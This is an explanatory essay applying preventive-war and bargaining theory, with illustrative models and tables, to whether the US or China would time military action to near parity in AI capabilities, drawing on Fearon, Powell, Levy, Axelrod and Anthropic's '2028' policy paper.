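# Would a state time a military move to a moment of near parity in AI?

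## What does it mean to time a military move to near parity in AI?

Many governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military power. Two countries, the United States and China, have companies that build AI systems at or near the limit of current technology, and the American companies are ahead. If that lead matters in war, changes in its size give each government a reason to prefer one moment for using force over another. One such moment might be near parity, when the two sides' AI capabilities are almost equal. A state that is catching up might wait until then to act, while the leading state might act earlier to keep its rival from reaching that point.

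### Leader, follower and gap

The leader is the state ahead in a given capability, and the follower is the state behind. The lag is how long the follower takes to reach that capability after the leader has reached it. If American laboratories train a model in January that can find a certain class of software flaw, and Chinese laboratories do the same in July, the lag is six months. A fast follower reproduces each of the leader's advances within months.

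How far a follower trails a leader in ability depends on both the lag in time and the pace of progress. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every *d* months and that the follower trails by *L* months. The leader's score is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's. If the lag and the doubling time are both eight months, the leader scores twice as high. If the doubling time then falls to four months, the gap widens and the leader scores four times as high, even though the lag is still eight months.

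Near parity in AI means a gap too small for either side to rely on in a war. It can't be defined as a fixed number of months, because a three-month lead could be decisive if the newest model made it possible to get through the other side's defences, and a two-year lead could be trivial if neither army had put its models to use. The gap may be in frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models at a given time, or in fielded capability, which is what armed forces can use in operations. Two states can be near parity in frontier models but far apart in fielded capability.

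"Military move" also covers a wide range of actions. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the defence analyst Karl Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as possible ways to attack a rival's AI effort, and laboratories, chip factories, data centres and power supplies as possible targets. A state might also use force for an older aim, such as territory, and time the attack according to the balance in AI. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either power might hit the other's AI sector even if AI had not caused the war.

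### Preventive, preemptive and opportunistic attack

A window is a limited period when a state's chances in a war are better than they are before or after. A state's response to a window depends on its motive, and political scientists distinguish three motives.

In a preventive attack, a state uses force now because it expects the balance of power to shift against it later. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the logic as "better now than later". Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is a standard example. Iraq had no bomb and was not about to attack, but Israel feared that the reactor might let it build one.

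In a preemptive attack, a state strikes because it believes the other side is about to. Van Evera gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as an example in his lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*. Preemption and prevention are easy to confuse because both lead a state to move first, but Levy distinguishes them by what the attacker wants. A preemptive attacker would prefer no war but sees no way to avoid one, while a preventive attacker wants a war soon because it fears a worse one later.

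In an opportunistic attack, a state uses force for gain because conditions are favourable, and it need not fear the other side. In December 1740, Frederick II of Prussia invaded Silesia, a rich Austrian province, less than two months after the young Maria Theresa had inherited the Austrian lands. He invaded because he wanted the province and Austria was weak, not because Austria was about to attack or outgrow Prussia.

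Real decisions mix these motives. Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause, and he prefers to describe preventive logic as one cause among several. The distinctions are still useful for AI because the two sides would have different reasons to fight as the gap closed. The leader would have a preventive motive because it would be losing its advantage. A follower that attacked once it caught up would be acting opportunistically. Either side might preempt, whatever the size of the gap, if it believed the other was preparing to strike.

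### Four timings and the forecasts behind them

Choosing a moment means forecasting the gap. Four timings are worth testing, and each rests on a different forecast.

The leader might strike while its lead is greatest. This makes sense only if the leader thinks the gap is at its peak, or that it already has all the advantage it could use. A leader that expected to be further ahead next year would do better to wait, other things equal. The leader must also be able to recognise the peak, which is hard in a field where a single new model can change the ranking. In the extreme case, which Mueller mentions, the leader has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and uses force to stop anyone else from getting there. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask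 whether AGI could tempt states to fight to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. In the abstract of the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they judge war unlikely overall, but an attack to keep a monopoly more likely than one to prevent a monopoly.

The leader might instead wait and strike as the gap closes, when its decline is visible and its lead is smaller than it once was. It must believe that the follower will keep gaining, that milder remedies such as export controls have failed, and that its remaining lead is enough to win. The follower does not have to be about to overtake it. According to Levy, even a limited shift in power can prompt an attack, especially when the rising state is about to cross a threshold of military power, such as acquiring its first nuclear weapon. It is not settled whether AI has such a threshold.

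A follower that strikes early expects the opposite, that the gap will widen, perhaps for good, and attacks before the leader shuts it out. This fear depends on what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals without suffering unacceptable harm. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes and questions a belief in Washington's AI policy circles that whoever reaches AGI first will gain such a lead. To a follower that shares this belief, waiting looks like gradual surrender. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the argument that states will disable a rival's threatening AI project rather than let the rival turn a vastly more powerful system against them. History gives some reason for doubt. Levy observes that weaker states rarely attack stronger ones whose advantage is growing, though Japan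 in 1941 is an important exception.

The last timing, in which the follower waits until it is nearly level, requires the gap to be closing and the follower to be confident that it will go on closing. But a follower with that confidence might gain a lead by waiting another year, so a further assumption is needed to explain why it would move at near parity. The follower may expect to draw level but not to pull ahead, or it may fear that the leader will soon pull away again. Or near parity in AI may be all it needs, because it has another advantage, such as more ships or being closer to the battlefield. The Japanese thesis chapter *パワー・シフト理論* ("Power shift theory") reports Van Evera's view that rising states prefer to avoid war until the shift is complete. The chapter itself argues that a rising state may fight sooner when waiting would harm it more than the war would.

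Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and costlier. The two governments may also disagree about the trend. If both think the gap is closing, only the leader has a reason to hurry, and if both think it is widening, only the follower does. The situation is safest when the leader expects to pull away and the follower expects to catch up, since both would then prefer to wait. It is most dangerous when the leader expects to lose its lead and the follower expects to fall further behind, because both then have a motive to strike now, even though at least one has misread the trend. Van Evera thinks such misreadings are ordinary and describes windows as "common in perception, rare in reality."

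None of the four timings covers a follower that never attacks, either. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the result through espionage and put it to better use. In that case, an attack on the American laboratories would damage the source China was copying from.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

The question became more pressing in May 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a policy paper called *2028*. The paper describes two possible worlds in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects there to be AI systems powerful enough to transform economies and armies.

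In one scenario, the United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so a capability that American laboratories release in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic writes that in this scenario America's "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression." The sentence ends a paragraph on cyber defence, and Anthropic does not say which acts the lead would deter or how.

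In the other world, Washington has failed to act and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China adopts AI faster than the United States does across its economy and armed forces, so the balance of power shifts in its favour even though its models remain slightly worse. Chinese military hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere. Anthropic calls this a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" in its summary.

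Anthropic describes a close race as dangerous, but it does not say that Beijing would attack at near parity. It warns that in a close race companies would release models with less testing, governments would hesitate to regulate, and China would use AI for repression, hacking and influence abroad. It mentions Taiwan as a home of the chip industry, not as a target.

A reader could still infer from the two scenarios that the state that is behind should make a military move once the lead has gone, because a small lead deters aggression less than a huge one. This argument needs assumptions that Anthropic does not supply: that Beijing wants something it could get by force, that the American lead in AI is what holds it back, and that no other deterrent, nuclear or economic, is strong enough to replace that lead. It also assumes that the state is looking for opportunities to use force. The political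 scientist Richard Ned Lebow calls this the theory of "opportunity" behind deterrence, and he and Janice Gross Stein argue from case studies that need better explains why states resort to force.

The large, self-reinforcing lead that Anthropic recommends also carries a risk, because it gives a follower the most reason to fear exclusion and therefore to strike early. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see serious danger in an all-out race driven by expectations of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage. Anthropic does not discuss how Beijing might respond if it believed the lead was permanent.

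In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes Anthropic's claim that a government can field a new military capability "in weeks, not years." He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change armed forces, though he allows that AI could differ if it speeds up its own development. He also rejects the idea that China would make better use of equally capable models, noting that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, the United States would still be ahead in fielded forces when models were near parity, and a follower that timed its attack to that parity would be attacking at a bad time.

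Anthropic has a stake in the answer, though that does not make its forecast wrong. It competes with Chinese laboratories, and its three policy requests (tighter chip controls, action against copying, and support for exports of American AI) would each hurt those competitors or help American suppliers. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the company published during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls, and that it had earlier accused three Chinese firms of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Yet Anthropic has also been in dispute with its own government over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* recounts how the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk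 during that dispute, while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran.

### The case that a close balance restrains both sides

Many people have the opposite intuition, that war is least attractive when neither side can expect to win. At near parity, the leader has lost the advantage that would have limited its losses in an attack, and the follower has not yet gained one. Levy's account of prevention supports this in part, since the motive to attack grows with the probability of victory and shrinks as expected losses rise. Danger would then be greatest when one side is far ahead, which reverses Anthropic's ranking. The historical record of wars between near equals can partly test this. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon takes a third position, that a lead in AI would give neither China nor the United States much power to coerce the other because each can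 destroy the other with nuclear weapons.

Restraint through balance works only if both governments can see that the balance is close. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, doubts that they can. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI progress depends on datasets, private code and computing clusters, which are harder to inspect. She expects miscalculation to come more from this uncertainty than from the capabilities themselves. Two states at near parity might each believe they are ahead. Van Evera calls this false optimism and treats it as a cause of war in its own right, because a state that could foresee its defeat would not fight.

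## When does a leading state gain by attacking before its lead is lost?

A state that expects to lose its military lead seems to have a reason to attack while it is still ahead. The follower has just as good a reason to prevent the attack, because it is still weak and would probably lose. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why the follower doesn't simply offer the leader enough to keep the peace. The leader gains by attacking only if the follower can't make an offer that is worth as much to the leader as a war and that the follower would later keep to.

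### Why a bargain should beat a war

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. The range still exists when one side is stronger, but that side gets a larger share. A state's expectation of winning is therefore not enough to explain why it fights.

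Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments could still fail to reach a deal. The first is that they may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to bluff about it. If both players in the example feel sure of winning, each demands $80, and no split of the $100 will satisfy both. The second is a commitment problem, in which both governments prefer some deal to war but at least one would have an incentive to break it.

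He gives less weight to another possibility, that some prizes can't be divided. People who describe the AI race as having a single winner seem to have such a prize in mind. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, so this is a commitment problem as well.

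### The commitment problem

Suppose the follower is weak this year and will be strong next year. To prevent an attack, the follower must offer the leader benefits worth at least as much as the leader could win by fighting now. If it can't provide all of them at once, it has to promise some for later years. By then it will be strong enough to demand better terms, and no court or police force can make a state keep its promise. The leader foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage.

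In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it fears that its rival will one day invade, as in the usual picture of preventive war. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but dominating Gulf oil would have given it a great deal of leverage over the United States.

The problem arises in Fearon's model even though both governments agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, and each fully understands the other's motives. The leader has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than give way, the follower would gain no extra leverage by growing stronger, and the leader would not need to attack this year.

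Fearon accepts Levy's point, made as early as *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), that fears of decline rarely cause a war by themselves. He argues that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to risk war in 1914, but that other causes also contributed. For Levy, only a shift in military power creates a preventive motive, so a country that is losing its commercial lead in AI has one only if it also expects its chances in a war to get worse.

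### A condition for attacking now

Simple algebra shows how much worse they have to get. Suppose the two states dispute something that yields one unit of value a year, such as control of a territory. The leader would win a war this year with probability *p*, and from next year on with probability *p* − *D*. War reduces the value the leader receives by *c* units a year, and the winner keeps the prize for good. The leader gives each year's value δ times the weight of the previous year's, where δ is between 0 and 1.

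If the leader fights now, it can expect *p* − *c* every year, which adds up to (*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ).

If the leader doesn't fight, the follower can concede at most the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the follower needs to offer only what the leader could then get by fighting, *p* − *D* − *c* a year. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(*p* − *D* − *c*)/(1 − δ) to the leader.

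Fighting is worth more than peace when

δ*D* > (1 − δ)(1 − *p* + *c*).

This is Fearon's condition in different notation. He states the odds from the follower's side and counts the cost of war as a single sum rather than a yearly one.

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI. They are based on a δ of 0.9 and a war that costs the leader 0.2 a year. The third column gives the best peace the follower could offer if the leader's chance of winning were not going to fall.

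| Leader's chance of winning now | Value of fighting now | Best peace with no fall | Smallest fall that makes fighting pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 0.028 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.044 |
| 0.65 | 4.5 | 5.05 | 0.061 |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.078 |

A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning gains by attacking if it expects that chance to fall by about four and a half percentage points. For a leader with an even chance, the expected fall must be nearly eight points. The threshold is lower for the stronger leader because the follower has less to offer it. If the follower concedes the whole prize this year, the stronger leader gains only 0.4 more than it would by fighting, while the leader with even odds gains 0.7 more. A smaller future loss is therefore enough to offset the concession for the stronger leader.

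A high enough cost rules out war altogether. If the leader has a 0.8 chance of winning and the cost *c* is above 0.7, fighting brings it less than 0.1 a year. At these weights, that is worth less than taking the whole prize this year and nothing ever again. The leader can always accept nothing in later years instead of fighting, so no expected loss of power is large enough to make war worthwhile. Fearon measures cost relative to what is at stake, so *c* can be high because the war would be terrible or because the prize is small. Nuclear retaliation could clearly push *c* past such a limit.

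### How much depends on who sets the later terms

The result that a fall as small as 0.044 could start a war depends on an assumption about bargaining. In Fearon's model, the follower sets the terms once it has grown strong, and it leaves the leader with no more than the leader could get by fighting. The follower gets all the benefit of avoiding a war. Even in the later peace, the leader is as badly off as if it had borne the losses of a war, so those losses do little to deter it from attacking earlier.

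Powell lets the declining state make the offers. It gives the rising state only what that state could win by fighting and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Powell also assumes that war destroys a fraction of the prize. A very patient declining state is sure to fight if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives, is larger than the fraction destroyed. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the fall must exceed 0.25. With the same destruction, a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and a starting chance of winning of 0.8, the fall must be about 0.30, nearly seven times the figure from Fearon's model.

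Real bargaining would presumably lie somewhere between Fearon's model and Powell's, but the two can give very different results. Suppose that the leader's chance of winning drops from 0.8 to 0.5 within a year. In Fearon's model that drop is far more than enough to justify an attack, while in Powell's the leader is exactly indifferent between war and peace. Anyone who predicts that a state will attack because it is losing its lead is therefore also predicting how hard the follower would bargain after catching up.

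In both models, whether war occurs depends on how fast power shifts. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power over a single period exceeds the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting. In the example from Fearon's model, a fall of 0.3 in one year leads to war, but the same fall spread evenly over ten years does not, because the follower can make up for each year's loss of 0.03 with that year's concessions.

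### What near parity changes for the leader

The motive to attack depends on how far the leader expects to fall, not on the size of its lead. Neither a lasting lead, however large, nor lasting parity gives it a preventive motive. If *D* is zero, the left side of the condition is zero and the right side is positive, so peace is better at any cost of war. The motive is strongest when a large lead is about to disappear, because a strong leader needs less provocation and has further to fall.

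A leader would therefore attack mostly to prevent near parity. Once the two sides are level and expect to stay level, the loss that might have justified an attack has already happened. The exception is a leader that expects to be overtaken. If its chance of winning is 0.5 today and it expects 0.4 next year, the fall of 0.1 exceeds the 0.078 in the table. If that leader attacked now, it would be doing so at near parity, but because it expected further decline.

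Powell adds another route to war that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that trying to eliminate the threat would be cheaper in the long run. This could apply to two states that stay level only by spending heavily on AI and on the forces that use it. Lasting parity removes the commitment problem described above, but it doesn't reduce this expense.

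All of this concerns the chance of winning a war, which depends on fielded capability. If the gap between the two countries' frontier models closed but their armed forces performed as before, *D* would be close to zero. A leading state that confused the gap in models with the gap in fielded capability might see a threat where there was none, or miss one growing in the other side's armed forces.

### What the leader can see

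The algebra assumes that the leader knows how far its chances will fall and when, but with a new military technology it usually doesn't. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models the spread of such a technology. It finds that when neither side has the technology, war is more likely if one side has a better chance of getting it than the other. Once one side has it, war is more likely if the shift in power from the other side getting it would be large, likely and durable. Durability is the most doubtful of these conditions for AI. A leader that expects to regain its edge with the next generation of models has less to fear than one that expects to lose it for good.

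Whether the leader attacks also depends on how well it can see the follower's programme. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, not from autonomous economic growth. If the leader can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the follower knows that a large programme would be attacked before it could shift power, and so doesn't start one. If investments can stay hidden, the follower may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the leader may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

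AI fits the peaceful case badly. In a short essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's argument to AI and notes that satellite images give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity but not of the algorithms that run there. He expects AI capabilities to become harder to judge from outside as companies keep their best models internal for longer, although a spy in the right laboratory would help. Debs and Monteiro's argument brings out another difficulty, which is that a threat of war can deter a government from starting a secret weapons programme but is much less likely to deter a whole economy from developing a technology it wants for commercial reasons. Much of AI's military value may come from that commercial development.

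Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that may be developing nuclear weapons and another that has only imperfect information about its progress. Without an agreement to stop the programme, the watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. An earlier attack might be unnecessary, since the programme could stall on its own. But waiting is risky, because the weapon may arrive by surprise, or the watching state may still attack a programme that was nowhere near success. If the weapon does arrive, the two sides in the model settle on terms that reflect the new balance and do not fight, as Bas and Coe prove in their appendix.

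This model comes closer than the others to placing the leader's attack near parity, because a leader that waits until the last moment will strike when the gap looks small. It assumes, as with nuclear programmes, that the attacker loses little by waiting, since a state without a bomb is not much harder to attack a month before it gets one than five years before. A follower in AI, however, may get stronger at every step. Better AI could improve its cyber and air defences long before it draws level, so the leader's chance of success would fall while it waited for clearer information. The best time to attack, if there was one, would then come earlier.

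More information can also alarm a state. Delaney thinks war would probably be less likely if both sides knew what each other's AI could do, but he allows that what a country learned might worry it more. Powell describes something similar in 1939, when British leaders grew more certain of Hitler's aims and learned that they were not willing to satisfy him.

### Would a government act on a forecast?

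A state that attacks preventively accepts the certain harm of a war now to avoid a loss that may never come. Governments have good reason to doubt forecasts about AI, and the condition can account for this doubt by multiplying the expected fall in the leader's chance of winning by the probability that the fall happens. If the leader's chance of winning is 0.8 and a rival's breakthrough would cut it to 0.5, the leader gains by attacking in Fearon's version if it thinks the breakthrough is at least 15 per cent likely in the coming year, and in Powell's version only if it thinks the breakthrough is certain.

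Doubt does less to prevent war when the feared loss is total. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Because nobody could then hold that country to its promises, he sees a strong case for attacking first. (He calls this a pre-emptive war, though it is preventive in the sense used here.) One commenter put the chance of such an advantage below 10 per cent and thought governments would probably be just as sceptical. Another expected other governments to see superintelligence as a commercial product and to recognise its military uses only slowly.

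Suppose a rival were sure to reach superintelligence next year, and a decisive advantage would leave the leader with no chance of winning a war. With the same costs as before, the leader gains by attacking if it puts the probability of that advantage above about 7 per cent in Fearon's version, or about 38 per cent in Powell's. Delaney's estimate would justify an attack in both versions. An estimate just under 10 per cent, the top of the sceptical reader's range, would justify one only in Fearon's. Scepticism therefore makes an attack less likely, but the leader may have to be very sceptical if it expects the follower to bargain hard. The costs assumed here are also far lower than those of a nuclear war.

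Impatience may do more than doubt to keep governments from attacking. A president who expects to leave office in a few years may care little about the balance of power a decade from now. If the leading state gives next year 0.6 of this year's weight instead of 0.9, the fall needed to make fighting worthwhile in Fearon's version rises from 0.044 to about 0.27. But Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country as a whole if victory would improve its own chances of staying in office.

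### Cheaper ways to deal with the decline

The leader usually has options besides war and doing nothing. It can restrict the follower's access to chips, protect its own laboratories against theft, sabotage the follower's work, or spend more on its own. These measures can remove the motive for war by slowing the loss of the lead enough, even if they don't prevent it. In Fearon's version of the example, a leader that expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.8 to 0.5 within a year has a reason to attack. If export controls spread the same decline evenly over seven years, the yearly loss drops to 0.043, just below the level at which the leader would gain by attacking.

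An attack might also do little more than delay the follower. In the model, victory settles the dispute for good, but in practice bombed data centres can be rebuilt, and the researchers may survive. If victory held the follower back for only five years after the year of the attack, the smallest fall that would make fighting worthwhile would rise from 0.044 to about 0.11. The leader would then have to compare war with chip controls, which also delay the follower and are far less destructive.

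The milder measures also carry risks. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises a warning from Bas and Coe that sabotage, better intelligence and similar steps against nuclear programmes can have counterintuitive effects, and that a policy meant to discourage possible proliferators may encourage some of them. Chip controls could also persuade a follower that the leader means to shut it out for good, which would change the follower's reasons for waiting.

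The follower can also reduce the leader's incentive to attack. Fearon observes that a rising state may gain by limiting its new strength, or by transferring some of the sources of that strength to its rival, if this prevents an attack. European powers once did something like this when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains. In AI, the follower might accept a cap on its computing power or agree to shared access to the most capable models. The leader would need to be able to verify that the follower was keeping to the cap, but the follower might not want inspectors to learn enough about its systems to attack them.

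*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) notes that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war. It describes preventive war as the preferred response of declining authoritarian leaders and claims that no democracy has ever started one. The claim about democracies would be reassuring, since the country with the lead in AI models is a democracy, but it depends on a strict definition of preventive war. Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor in 1981 was a preventive attack, even if it was too small to count as a war. Levy also discusses Israel's decision to start the Sinai War of 1956 as a case in which the preventive motive may have been necessary, though other conditions were necessary too.

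## When does a state that is catching up gain by waiting?

A follower that is gaining on its rival has better odds in a war each year, which is a reason to put the war off. But while it waits, it goes without whatever it wants to take by force. It should wait as long as another year's improvement in its odds is worth more than what it loses by waiting that year, and attack once that stops being true.

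### The follower's stopping problem

Suppose the follower wants a prize worth 1, and a war would cost it 0.3 whether it won or lost. If its chance of winning after *t* years is *p*(*t*), an attack in year *t* is worth *p*(*t*) − 0.3 at the time. The follower discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, so today it values that attack at e^(−0.1*t*) × (*p*(*t*) − 0.3). While its odds are improving, the best moment comes when

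*p*′(*t*) = 0.1 × (*p*(*t*) − 0.3).

The left side is how fast the follower's odds are rising. The right side is what the follower loses by waiting, a year's interest on the value of the war it is postponing. The numbers are illustrative, like those for the leader.

Suppose the follower's odds of winning a war start at 0.3 and level off at 0.5, following the curve *p*(*t*) = 0.5 − 0.2e^(−0.5*t*), with *t* in years. At the start, a war would bring the follower nothing, so it loses nothing by waiting, and its odds are rising at ten percentage points a year. After about 3.6 years, its odds have reached 0.47 and are rising at only 1.7 points a year. The follower would now lose as much as it gained by waiting another year, so it does best to attack at this point, near parity.

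The follower stops waiting there because its odds have nearly stopped improving. Parity itself has no special value. If the odds level off at 0.7 instead (0.7 − 0.4e^(−0.5*t*)), the follower reaches even odds after 1.4 years but waits another 2.2 years, until its odds are 0.63. The extra wait raises the value of the war by about a third.

| Follower's forecast of its odds | Best time to attack | Odds at that time | Value today |
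|---|---|---|---|
| Rise from 0.3 and level off at 0.5 | 3.6 years | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Rise from 0.3 and level off at 0.7 | 3.6 years | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Rise from 0.3 to a peak of 0.5 in year 3, then fall | 2.6 years | 0.496 | 0.15 |
| Fall from 0.3 | Now or never | 0.30 | 0 |

In the third row, parity is temporary, and the follower's odds peak there before falling. The odds follow a smooth curve, so the follower attacks about five months before the peak, when the small gain still to come is no longer worth the delay. If the odds rose in a straight line and then dropped suddenly, it would attack at the peak. Either way, it has to recognise the peak in advance, which may be difficult because a government whose position has improved for three years may well expect it to improve for another year.

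A follower whose chance of winning will only fall gains nothing by waiting. It attacks now if a war is worth fighting today, and otherwise never does. With a 0.3 chance of winning and a cost of 0.3, it gains nothing by attacking. If the cost were 0.2, it would attack at once.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a follower that is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. The paper argues that if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the follower has little reason to strike, because it would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If AI quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, staying at peace may hurt the follower more than a losing war would. Japan's leaders faced something like this choice in 1941. The example above leaves this choice out because it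 assumes that a follower that never fights ends up no worse off than it is today.

The table also makes the best date look more precise than it is. When the odds level off at 0.5, attacking at any time between the second and sixth years gives the follower at least 88 per cent of the most it could get. An election, a crisis or the readiness of its landing ships could easily matter more than the exact size of the gap.

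These are odds of winning a war, which may be even well before or well after the two sides' AI models draw level.

### What the follower can get without fighting

The example also assumes that the follower gets nothing during peace. Suppose instead that it already has a share of the prize, such as trade with a territory it would like to rule, and would lose that share by going to war. If the share is a fifth of the prize, the follower gains from war only if it expects to get more than 0.2 of the prize after costs. Its chance of winning never quite reaches 0.5, which is too low given the costs in the example, so it never attacks.

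Once the odds have settled near 0.5, a war is worth about 0.2 to the follower, and the leader could offer slightly more than that every year. The commitment problem is weak because power is no longer shifting. An attack at lasting parity therefore needs some other cause, such as the leader refusing to share the prize on any terms, or each government believing it would win.

A follower that waits longer may not have to fight at all. *Jihad over Centuries* (2022) simulates a rising power that can challenge a status quo power, which then concedes or resists. The probability of immediate conflict increases as the rising power draws level and moves moderately ahead, then drops sharply once it is much stronger. The probability that it challenges and wins a concession increases throughout. These results come from one set of assumed values, but they suggest that a follower confident of gaining a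 large lead should wait until it has that lead before making demands. However, a concession can still be followed by conflict in the next period, and in the simulation this is much more likely when the rising power is far stronger than when it is moderately stronger.

### The leader may move first

The most serious omission is any response by the leader while the follower waits for the best moment. In the first example, the leader's chance of winning starts at 0.7 and falls by almost 0.08 in the first year. With the same cost of war and discounting, Fearon's condition for a preventive attack requires a fall of only 0.067, so the leader would gain by attacking in the first year. In Powell's version, a fall of 0.08 is far too small for the leader to gain by attacking.

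The leader and the follower are therefore most dangerous at different times. By the time the follower is ready to attack, its odds of winning have almost stopped improving, and the leader has little motive left for a preventive attack. A follower that plans to attack near parity must first survive the years when that motive is stronger.

The risk of being attacked makes waiting less attractive. Suppose the follower faces a steady 20 per cent a year risk of an attack by the leader that would leave it with nothing. It should then discount the future at 30 per cent a year instead of 10. If its odds level off at 0.5, its best time to act moves from 3.6 years to about two, when its odds are only 0.43. The leader may see that the follower now has a reason to hurry, and may become more likely to strike as a result, which shortens the follower's wait again. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise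 Attack* (1958) examined whether two rational players could drive up the chance of an attack in this way, each reacting to the other's fears.

The follower can try to make the leader less likely to attack. In a model of trade wars, *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) shows that a rising power may choose to keep a costly trade barrier. The barrier reduces what the winner of a trade war would gain, so the declining power is less willing to start one. A follower in AI might likewise hold back some visible military programme until the leader could no longer gain by attacking. It could also hide the programme, but Debs and Monteiro argue that a leader that suspects hidden programmes may attack on weak evidence.

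### Weapons that using spoils

The follower in these examples can store up its strength and use all of it later. But some capabilities lose value while they are stored, and others work only until the enemy learns of them. Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) treats cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as versions of one problem. Each can produce a surprise, but using it risks revealing it to the enemy. A government has to decide whether the current event is important enough to justify that risk, or whether to save the resource for a bigger event that may never come.

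He illustrates the choice with a dice game in which each roll sets the stakes and staying in the game costs money. On average, a player who acts on any roll makes $7, one who waits for a three or higher makes $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3. The best policy for this kind of problem is to use the resource when the stakes are above a certain threshold and otherwise keep it.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, apply the same reasoning to ways of breaking into a rival's computers. Many of these rely on zero-day exploits, which take advantage of software flaws that the defender does not yet know about. The two researchers describe a cyber resource by two probabilities. Persistence (*P*) is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it. Stealth (*S*) is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does. The value of the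 resource is

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)].

Here *s* is the stakes in a given year, *T* is the threshold for using the resource, *G*(*T*) is the average gain when the owner uses it, and *w* is the weight on next year's value compared with this year's. The owner knows this year's stakes but only the probabilities of later ones. Raising the threshold saves the resource for more important occasions, so the owner uses it less often but for larger gains, and runs a greater risk of losing it unused.

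In their main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, *w* is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. Their calculations give these results, among others:

| Persistence | Best threshold | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 (use it at once) | 3.85 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.52 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 7.69 |

The owner of a resource should wait longer to use it if it has high persistence, meaning that it keeps well when unused. There is less reason to save a resource with high stealth, meaning that it is likely to survive being used. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold, which is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner should act, falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The owner should also be more patient when stakes are occasionally enormous. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an owner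 with persistence of 0.8 and stealth of 0.4 should ignore the three lowest levels instead of the two lowest.

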